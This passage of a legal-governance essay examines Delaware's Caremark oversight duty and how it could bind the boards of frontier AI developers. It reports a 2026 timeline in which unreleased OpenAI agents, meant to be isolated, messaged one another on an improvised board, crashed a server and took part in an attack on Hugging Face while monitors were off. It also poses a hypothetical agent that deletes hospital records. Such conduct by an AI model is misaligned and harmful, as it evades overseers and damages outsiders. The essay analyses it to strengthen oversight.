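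Shareholders did better after the Blue Bell ruling. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) reports that by November 2022, Delaware judges had refused to dismiss oversight claims in four of the next nine opinions. Nine opinions are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true rate at which claims survive dismissal could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

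Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied a much larger sample, all the Delaware oversight cases decided since 1996. He found that courts rarely impose liability for breach of the oversight duty and concluded that the "revolution" in oversight was more rhetoric than reality.

Any count of decided cases leaves out suits that ended without an opinion. Erickson (2010) pointed out in *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* that many studies of litigation use only the decisions available in legal databases. She instead collected full case records for shareholder suits in federal courts, from complaint to final judgment.

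The success rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose 100 shareholders inspect board documents after a scandal. Sixty find little and give up. Of the 40 who sue, 10 settle before any ruling and 30 get a written opinion, and 6 of those 30 claims survive. Counting only the written opinions gives a success rate of 20%. If settlements also count as successes, the rate is 40% of those who sued (16 of 40) and 16% of those who investigated.

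The mix of cases also changes. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that virtually every corporate fiasco now leads to an oversight suit. If many of the extra suits are weak, the survival rate will fall even if judges treat strong cases as before. These figures also provide little evidence about AI, because no Delaware court had decided an AI oversight claim by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

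The sums in the table are an even worse guide to what an average suit recovers, because the news covers a $190 million settlement but not a suit that the shareholder drops.

### Who pays

Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover legal costs and settlements when someone sues their directors or officers. In a derivative suit, the insurer pays the settlement to the company that bought the policy. At Meta, the directors accused of failing the company therefore paid none of the $190 million settlement.

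Insurance also helps explain why so few cases reach judgment. Directors' liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only after a final court judgment establishes it. Directors accused of bad faith therefore have a strong reason to settle while the insurer will still pay. Shareholders do too, because after a judgment of bad faith they might have to collect from the directors personally.

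Blue Bell's directors were unusual in going to trial without directors' insurance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). The company asked its general liability insurers to pay for the defence of Marchand's suit, but they went to court to avoid paying and won in 2022. The ruling also left Blue Bell to pay the $60 million settlement itself (Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022)). It concerned general liability policies, so it doesn't show that directors' insurance wouldn't have paid.

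Insurance must weaken deterrence to some extent, because people worry less about a bill that someone else will pay. But insured directors still face years of litigation, public questioning and damage to their reputations. Marchand's suit had lasted more than eight years when the trial began. Insurers could even strengthen deterrence by charging more to companies whose boards have no reporting system, though it is hard to tell from outside whether they price the risk that carefully. Without insurance, many careful people would probably refuse to become directors.

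### Whether boards change or only their paperwork

Suits change companies' formal arrangements. Caremark got a compliance committee, Boeing committed to a safety committee and Meta promised to monitor privacy more strictly. Shiman accepts that the doctrine has reshaped boardroom practice, even though courts seldom impose liability. Showing that the new arrangements prevent harm is much harder. Boeing's safety committee met about every six weeks and a door plug still came off one of its planes, but nobody knows how many accidents the committee prevented.

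The best evidence comes from *Paying for Failure* (2025), by Dasgupta, Shao and Xia, which examines directors' pay after a company's oversight failures. After environmental failures, boards cut directors' pay, and the companies then released significantly less of certain harmful chemicals. Pay and emissions also fell at other companies that shared a director with the offender. The lower emissions are evidence that the companies changed their operations and not just their board records. The study is weaker evidence about the cause, because bad publicity may have led to both the pay cuts and the lower emissions. Its findings about pay cuts also may not apply to lawsuits.

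The same study found no change in pay after cybersecurity failures. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that boards and investors blame these failures on outside attackers or specialised operational faults. A board might likewise treat an AI agent's failure as a problem for the engineers, even though the directors had decided how much the company would spend on monitoring the agent.

Legal risk can also lead directors to avoid whatever attracts lawsuits without overseeing the company any better. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes how companies responded when directors' legal exposure changed. Some appeared to improve their oversight by changing who sat on the compensation committee. Others reduced pay and insider trading, both of which may provoke suits.

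A particular worry is that the threat of a suit could discourage written warnings. Clovis's slides became evidence against the directors who had seen them, so a manager might conclude that it is safer to deliver bad news by telephone. One Teligent executive did resist putting an FDA inspection on a slide, although the reason he gave was not fear of a lawsuit. But judges also held omissions from the minutes against the directors of Blue Bell and Teligent. A board therefore has good reason to record a warning that it answered promptly, while a manager who has bad news and no solution has a reason to keep it off paper.

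Researchers can't easily count the warnings that people decided not to write. A company using AI agents can at least reduce the temptation to leave incidents unrecorded by having the monitor automatically create the first record of each one. The manager can then add an explanation but can't choose whether the incident is recorded.

### Too strong or too weak

Some scholars worry that the duty of oversight could let plaintiffs sue over any corporate failure. According to *Red Flags and Caremark*, the law professor Stephen Bainbridge wondered whether the duty might "swallow the whole of corporate law". Almost any loss looks avoidable afterwards, and a plaintiff can usually find a report that somebody should have taken more seriously.

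The SolarWinds directors won their case, and Boeing's directors won theirs in 2026. In another 2026 case, about the investment company B. Riley Financial, the Court of Chancery explained that shareholders cannot use oversight claims to second-guess failed investments. Directors must oversee their own company's compliance systems, but this duty does not extend to detecting wrongdoing at another business, even one in which the company has a large stake (Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026)).

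Others think the duty has been too weak. Aneiros and Woody (2023) describe boards as having had "nearly unlimited protection" whatever happened on their watch, though they think that protection has recently begun to wane. Charles Elson, a retired law professor, told Bloomberg Law that the 1996 test was so demanding that nobody expected a board to fail it. (He sits on Blue Bell's board and on its special litigation committee.)

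Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, points out that a company can harm outsiders in pursuit of profit without paying for the harm. She proposes serving the public interest by strengthening directors' duties to acquire information. A derivative suit is a poor way to compensate the public, because any recovery goes to the company. Even if Marchand's estate wins, the families of the three people who died will get nothing from the case. People harmed by an AI agent would likewise need their own claim to be compensated.

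Shiman argues that the duty's reputation has outgrown what the courts actually do. If he is right, directors may be overestimating their risk of being sued. That could make companies spend too much on compliance, but it could also be why the duty works at all, because a board that overestimates the risk may set up a useful reporting line in response. This benefit may not last, since the board's lawyers may eventually correct the mistake.

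Delaware's judges also have to consider that companies can leave. More than 60% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, and their fees supply over a quarter of the state's budget, according to Insurance Journal. Texas law, by contrast, presumes that directors act in good faith. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that the court could use the Blue Bell case to explain how companies should comply while setting the standard for liability so high that it has "no real bite". Even such a ruling would be useful to someone overseeing AI agents, because it would describe in detail what a board should have known.

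### Less evidence for the next case

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended its law to limit most books-and-records requests to formal board documents. This is the change most likely to weaken oversight suits. Ryan Philp, a lawyer cited by Legal Dive, credits thorough document requests for the increase in cases that survive dismissal. Bloomberg Law describes the amendment as a direct response to the rising number of oversight claims and to high-profile companies leaving the state.

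Zurn's 2021 ruling in the Boeing case relied partly on an email from one director to another. A shareholder would now find that kind of email much harder to get.

The amendment could also give some managers another reason to keep bad news out of the board's papers, because shareholders can now get those papers much more easily than emails. A company that wants its directors to be informed should therefore require managers to include serious warnings in the board papers.

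If fewer oversight cases survive after 2025, it will be hard to tell whether boards improved or shareholders could not get the emails.

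## Applying the standard to the boards of frontier AI developers

Meta is the only frontier developer among the companies in those cases, and its shareholders sued over users' privacy. But Delaware's duty of oversight also covers the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet. Whether anyone could enforce that duty depends partly on how each company chooses its directors and who can sue them.

### Who governs each company

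Anthropic went public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose and other people's interests alongside profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three.

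Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' power comes from a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The Trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the Trust's four directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

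OpenAI's business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all its directors and owns 26% of it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI agreed to as a condition of its restructuring, preserves this power.

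The Foundation's independence is less clear, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is a Foundation director who does not. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that the Foundation must have a second such director within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation as such a director in September 2026. He observes the company's board meetings but has no vote.

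Alphabet and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations whose founders hold most of the votes. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, is a Texas corporation that Musk controls.

### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

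This duty is weaker than it sounds. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors satisfy it if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders have a harder time suing directors who put safety before profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue directors who did the opposite.

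Even shareholders need a large stake to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the stake required. Lichtenberg reports that about 847 million shares make up roughly 5% of the company, so 2% would be some 340 million. Each co-founder owns about 240 million, so none could have met the 2% test alone.

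OpenAI has no listed shares, so the 2% threshold still applies. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, values the Foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion. At that valuation, a shareholder would need a stake worth about $15 billion to meet the threshold.

An oversight claim is not an action to enforce the balancing duty, so the holder of a single share could probably bring one, provided that they already owned the share at the time of the alleged oversight failure. A shareholder worried about safety would therefore do better to argue that the directors ignored a warning than that they struck the wrong balance.

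OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule on safety and security. The memorandum requires the company's charter to make them consider only its mission, and never shareholders' financial interests, when they decide such issues. Regions Bank's directors allegedly let the bank keep charging illegal fees to protect its income. An OpenAI director who kept a dangerous agent running for revenue would break the company's charter, even if no statute applied. However, *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues. A decision to cut the monitoring budget, for example, could plausibly be described as a financial decision rather than a safety issue.

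### How Texas and Nevada change the risk

A company can reduce its directors' risk of a suit by choosing another state's law. *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026) explains that Texas lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of it before they may bring a derivative suit. Tesla chose the full 3%, a stake worth about $42 billion in October 2026. Small shareholders may combine their holdings, but they have trouble finding one another.

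Texas also protects directors unless they committed fraud or intentional misconduct, exceeded the company's legal powers, or knowingly broke the law. And a company may refuse to show documents to a shareholder who is suing it or expects to, so the shareholder may never get the facts needed for a complaint.

SpaceX has gone further with the terms of its stock market listing, which require shareholders to take disputes to the Texas Business Court or to arbitration and bar class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes these terms as untested and reports that lawyers expect a challenge.

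Nevada, where Musk founded xAI, sets a similar standard. A director owes damages only if a shareholder shows intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, unless the company's articles make directors liable for more. Delaware courts have not decided whether directors are liable for knowingly ignoring a serious danger that involves no violation of the law. In Texas or Nevada, a shareholder suing over such a danger would have to persuade a judge that doing nothing was intentional misconduct.

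| | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Special obstacles to a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | The Trust chooses four, the founders three | Few beyond the usual Delaware ones since it listed its shares |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation | Few people own shares |
| Alphabet | Delaware corporation | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding most votes | Only the usual Delaware ones |
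| Meta | Delaware corporation | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes | Only the usual Delaware ones |
| SpaceX | Texas corporation | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most votes | Arbitration, and stronger legal protection for directors |

### What these boards have a right to hear

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The Safety and Security Committee is responsible for overseeing major releases and can delay them (OpenAI, 2025). The chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes.

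Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive the information that managers regularly give the board, plus anything further they give it about safety. But this right covers only what managers choose to tell the board. At Blue Bell, managers gave the board good news about sanitation audits, and an observer with Kolter's right would have received the same news.

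Anthropic's trustees can themselves request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give trustees advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

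A right to ask for information helps a board only if it suspects there is something to ask about. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy went further, requiring a senior officer to update the board regularly on substantial breaches. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework assigned internal councils to review responses to dangerous capabilities and did not mention Alphabet's board.

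Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The directors can still intervene, since they have legal authority over the company. But if managers are allowed to decide alone, they might see no need to tell the board until afterwards.

### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

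OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave examples on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working.

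OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an independent review had attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security.

This does not really answer Toner's complaint, which was about what the directors were able to find out. The review explained why they acted. A board could fire a chief executive for misleading it about his investments and also have a false picture of his safety work. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

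The board also had less practical power than its legal rights suggested. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Because the directors relied on the chief executive for information, they had few choices once they stopped believing him. They might have done better with a head of safety who reported to them directly and whose information they could act on without firing anyone.

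Jesse Fried, a law professor, and Idan Reiter argue instead that directors whom investors cannot remove may overreach and damage their own cause, as happened at the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When its independent directors tried to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories, its owner, Unilever, responded by giving an Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's structure, in which a large enough majority of investors can end the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The threat may make the trustees more cautious, but Fried and Reiter accept that it may also make the Trust's directors less effective at protecting safety (Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’*,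 2026).

### What OpenAI's safety committee knew in 2026

Kolter's committee has used its power. He testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested that two models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had objected.

The attack on Hugging Face, however, came from models that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence for 2026:

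- **12 May:** AI agents that should have been isolated from one another were already exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
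- **Later in July:** About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible.

The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. So somebody could have told the committee on at least three occasions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack.

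Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Without staff, they will find it hard to check what managers tell them. A committee that mainly reviews releases can also miss a danger that arises during training, even though OpenAI's agreement with California covers model development. The committee could ask the company to report every escape from a test environment to Kolter within a day, whether or not a release was due.

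### Alphabet's new committee and the staff who resigned

Alphabet agreed in 2025 to settle a derivative suit in a California federal court by spending $500 million on compliance over ten years. Shareholders had accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust claims, and Alphabet denied wrongdoing. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the company would create a board committee to take over the oversight of risk and compliance from its audit committee. A group of senior vice-presidents would report on regulatory issues to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and another committee would bring together product managers and compliance staff.

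These reforms come closer to a working line of reporting than most settlements do, because they connect product teams to the board. But shareholders won them in a lawsuit over competition law, so the settlement does not by itself ensure that the new committee will hear about a Gemini model that evades monitoring. Alphabet could ensure this by adding AI safety to the committee's written duties.

Directors learn of some warnings from the newspapers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, by Digital Market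 Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

A court would probably not treat either statement as a red flag because, as reported, neither names a failed safeguard or a law the company broke, unlike the former Regions lawyer's complaint about overdraft fees. But Robinson's job had been to know how well OpenAI's safety work matched its reports. A director who read about his resignation could have asked to speak to him without managers present to find out which control he thought was broken. If he had named one, the board could have tested it.

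### One accident, five boards

Suppose a frontier AI developer incorporated in Delaware has seven directors and uses AI agents to run experiments overnight. A quarterly report in March mentions that nobody monitors 30% of the agents' activity. The June report puts the figure at 28%. In August, an agent working in the unmonitored part breaks into a company that runs appointment systems for hospitals and deletes its records. Hospitals cancel thousands of operations, and the developer pays $600 million to settle claims. A shareholder then sues the directors to recover that money for the developer.

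The result would depend on who read the two reports and what else was in them.

| What the directors knew and did | Closest case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports stopped with the research officer, and the board had no arrangement to hear about AI safety | Blue Bell | The reporting-system claim survives |
| The board saw both reports, with a plan for closing the gap that had fallen behind schedule | Boeing, 2026 | Dismissed |
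| The June report also described two attempted break-ins from the unmonitored part, and no director asked about them | No close match | Uncertain |
| Lawyers warned that the gap broke state law, and the directors put off the repair until after a product launch | Regions Bank | The red-flag claim survives |
| The directors got the same legal warning and ordered managers to disconnect the agents, but an officer ignored the order | McDonald's | Dismissed against the directors, but perhaps not against the officer |

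**If the reports never reached the board**, a red-flag claim would fail, because the directors could not have consciously ignored reports they never saw. But if the company depends on its agents and the board had no committee, schedule or rule for hearing about their safety, the shareholder would have a stronger claim that the board failed to set up oversight, as in the Blue Bell case. The directors might point out that California already requires the company to pass employees' complaints to them every quarter, but Strine rejected a similar argument about food regulations. The research officer, who read both reports and told no one, would also be at risk of liability.

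A plan that was behind schedule would probably be enough to protect the directors. The gap shrank by only two percentage points in three months, and at that rate it would take another three and a half years to close. A careful director would have asked for a faster plan or fewer agents. But Zurn found no bad faith at Boeing, even though its managers had not reduced the stamping errors, because they were trying and had told the board the truth.

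The version with two attempted break-ins is the hardest to decide. The warning closely matches the later harm, unlike in the 2026 Boeing case, but the attempts may not have broken any law. Hacking laws generally require intent, and courts have not settled whose intent counts when an AI agent acts alone. A judge who thinks a red flag can be a sign of coming "corporate trauma" would probably let the case go on, while one who requires an obvious breach of the law would dismiss it. The shareholder's chances would improve if the developer had promised in its published framework to monitor its research agents, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep such promises.

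Companies have some control over how much they promise. Not For Private Gain argues that the document OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework, which also covers models used internally. If so, OpenAI could break a promise in the older framework without necessarily breaking state law. To show a violation of SB 53, a shareholder would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in the narrower document.

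**A delay for the sake of a launch** gives the shareholder the strongest claim, because the directors knew about a breach of the law and chose to let it continue for money. At OpenAI, they would also have broken the company's charter. At SpaceX, the shareholder might have to go to arbitration, but Texas law does not protect directors who knowingly break the law.

Even this claim could fail on a technicality if only the three members of the board's safety committee saw the lawyers' warning. Three compromised directors out of seven is fewer than half, so the judge would dismiss the suit unless a fourth director had also seen the warning or lacked independence from one of the three. This gives a board a legal reason, though a poor one, to keep bad news in a small committee. The other four directors could have voted to stop the agents if they had seen the warning.

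In the last version, the directors responded properly and the harm happened anyway. They would probably avoid liability even if they had given the order a week late. But a board that checks whether its orders were carried out would have discovered in June that the agents were still connected, and the hospitals would have kept their records.

### Are boards that use self-improving AI already at risk?

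Stanford Law School argued in August 2026 that the boards of frontier AI developers already face potential liability under the duty of oversight. It defines self-improving systems narrowly, as those that make lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce their own intelligence, become better at making such changes over time, and do this with limited human approval. A programming agent that only corrects its mistakes during a task does not qualify.

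The argument is strongest on how central the risk is to the company's business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improvement the core of its business plan, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Such a company would find it hard to argue in court that the safety of self-improving systems was a minor operational matter. Selling many products would not help its case much. Stanford Law School points out that if they all depend on the same self-modifying system, a fault in that system could affect all of them.

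The legal part of the argument is weaker. Calling cybersecurity risk mission critical did not help the SolarWinds plaintiffs, because they could not show bad faith. Stanford Law School accepts that a shareholder would need specific facts showing bad faith, and that voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, are not law.

If a company uses self-improving AI, its board could certainly be sued after an accident. The suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss if the directors had no way of hearing about the risk, or if someone had told them the system was becoming impossible to monitor and they had approved it without asking for controls. A board with a committee and regular reports would probably win, even if the reports were mediocre. Boards that have set up no oversight are therefore already at risk, while most others mainly face the cost and embarrassment of a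 suit.

Stanford Law School compares a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 with one that ignored its lawyers' explanation of the law, and concludes that only the second has a bad-faith problem. That is true of a red-flag claim, but not of a claim that directors made no effort to stay informed. Blue Bell's directors did not know about the positive listeria tests, and the Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go on because they had made no effort to find out. It therefore does not follow that directors are safer if their lawyers say nothing.

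It also suggests that a logistics firm with a self-rewriting routing agent might make a clearer test case than an AI laboratory, because such a firm may have no safety committee. But the firm may also be too small for SB 53 to apply, which would leave the shareholder without a broken law to cite. A frontier developer that ignored its own published framework would probably be easier to sue.

The paper's practical advice is sounder than its prediction. It recommends that the board ask managers for a single set of documents describing how the system works, what the company logs, which changes need human approval, what would happen in an emergency and how the company complies with state law. A director could read the set in an evening and would notice if a part was missing.

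### Why a duty to the company is not enough

Directors owe the duty of oversight to their company, which may gain from a risk that falls mostly on other people. Suppose better monitoring costs $50 million a year and would prevent a 1% yearly chance of $20 billion in harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $200 million a year, so the monitoring is worth its cost to society as a whole. But if outsiders could recover only a tenth of their losses, the company's expected cost would be $20 million a year. It would save $30 million a year, on average, by not monitoring.

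A public benefit corporation's board may pay for monitoring even if skipping it would save money, and OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to weigh such savings against safety. This is an advantage over an ordinary company, but the public cannot sue either board for choosing badly.

Information for investors has the same bias. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Some risks affect both groups, since an accident that injured thousands of people would also hurt the share price. But a document written for investors need not include a danger that would leave Anthropic's finances intact, however many other people it threatened.

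Derivative suits also come late, because a shareholder normally has little to recover until the company has lost money. Lawyers' advice may still change what boards do before then, and shareholders can sometimes inspect documents earlier, but neither could reliably stop an AI agent that goes wrong overnight.

At a private company, there may be nobody willing to sue. OpenAI's investors want it to succeed, and its employees want to keep their jobs. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company would not sell shares to the public that year. Anthropic's listing gives more people a chance to sue, since anyone can now buy a share. But someone who bought one in December 2026 could not sue over a failure of oversight that ended in October.

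A catastrophe could also cause far more damage than any fund could cover. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. If one of its models caused $1 trillion of damage, all of that money would cover only about 13% of it. Directors' insurance would add almost nothing, and no payment could compensate people who had died.

The duty is still useful despite these limits. A reporting line that lets directors learn about a possible loss to the company will often let them learn about a danger to the public too, because the same unmonitored agent may cause both. At Boeing, for instance, both passengers and shareholders would have gained if someone had told the board about MCAS in time. The duty fails mainly when the board knows about a risk that the company can profitably impose on others, and in that case someone outside the company has to be able to intervene.

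### What public authorities could add

Attorneys general can act without owning shares. Under the memorandum, senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes.

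These powers protect OpenAI's structure better than they protect the public from a particular model. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about an escaped agent, although SB 53 may require a report to another state office. It also does not give the attorney general a say in whether OpenAI releases a model. The agreement exists because a charity controls OpenAI. No charity controls Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, so a state would need other legal grounds to demand a similar agreement from them.

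State regulators can fine a large developer for violating its published framework or reporting an incident late. The fines are small, but regulators do not have to prove bad faith or wait for a shareholder to lose money.

Members of Congress proposed stronger government powers over AI in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended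 actions.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the mismatch between the company's costs and the public's. In the example above, if outsiders could recover all their losses, the company's expected cost would rise from $20 million to $200 million a year, and buying the monitoring would save it money. Liability would not help much with a disaster that bankrupted the company, so government evaluators and the power to block a model would still matter. Transformer notes that most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

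Approval before release would come earlier than any lawsuit, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI had not yet released. Government evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have had a better chance of preventing it.

Any binding federal rule would also strengthen shareholders' claims, because directors who knowingly let the company break it would resemble Regions Bank's board more than SolarWinds'. But directors could not leave safety to the new regulator. Boeing's directors tried to rely on the 737 MAX's government certification, and Zurn rejected that defence.
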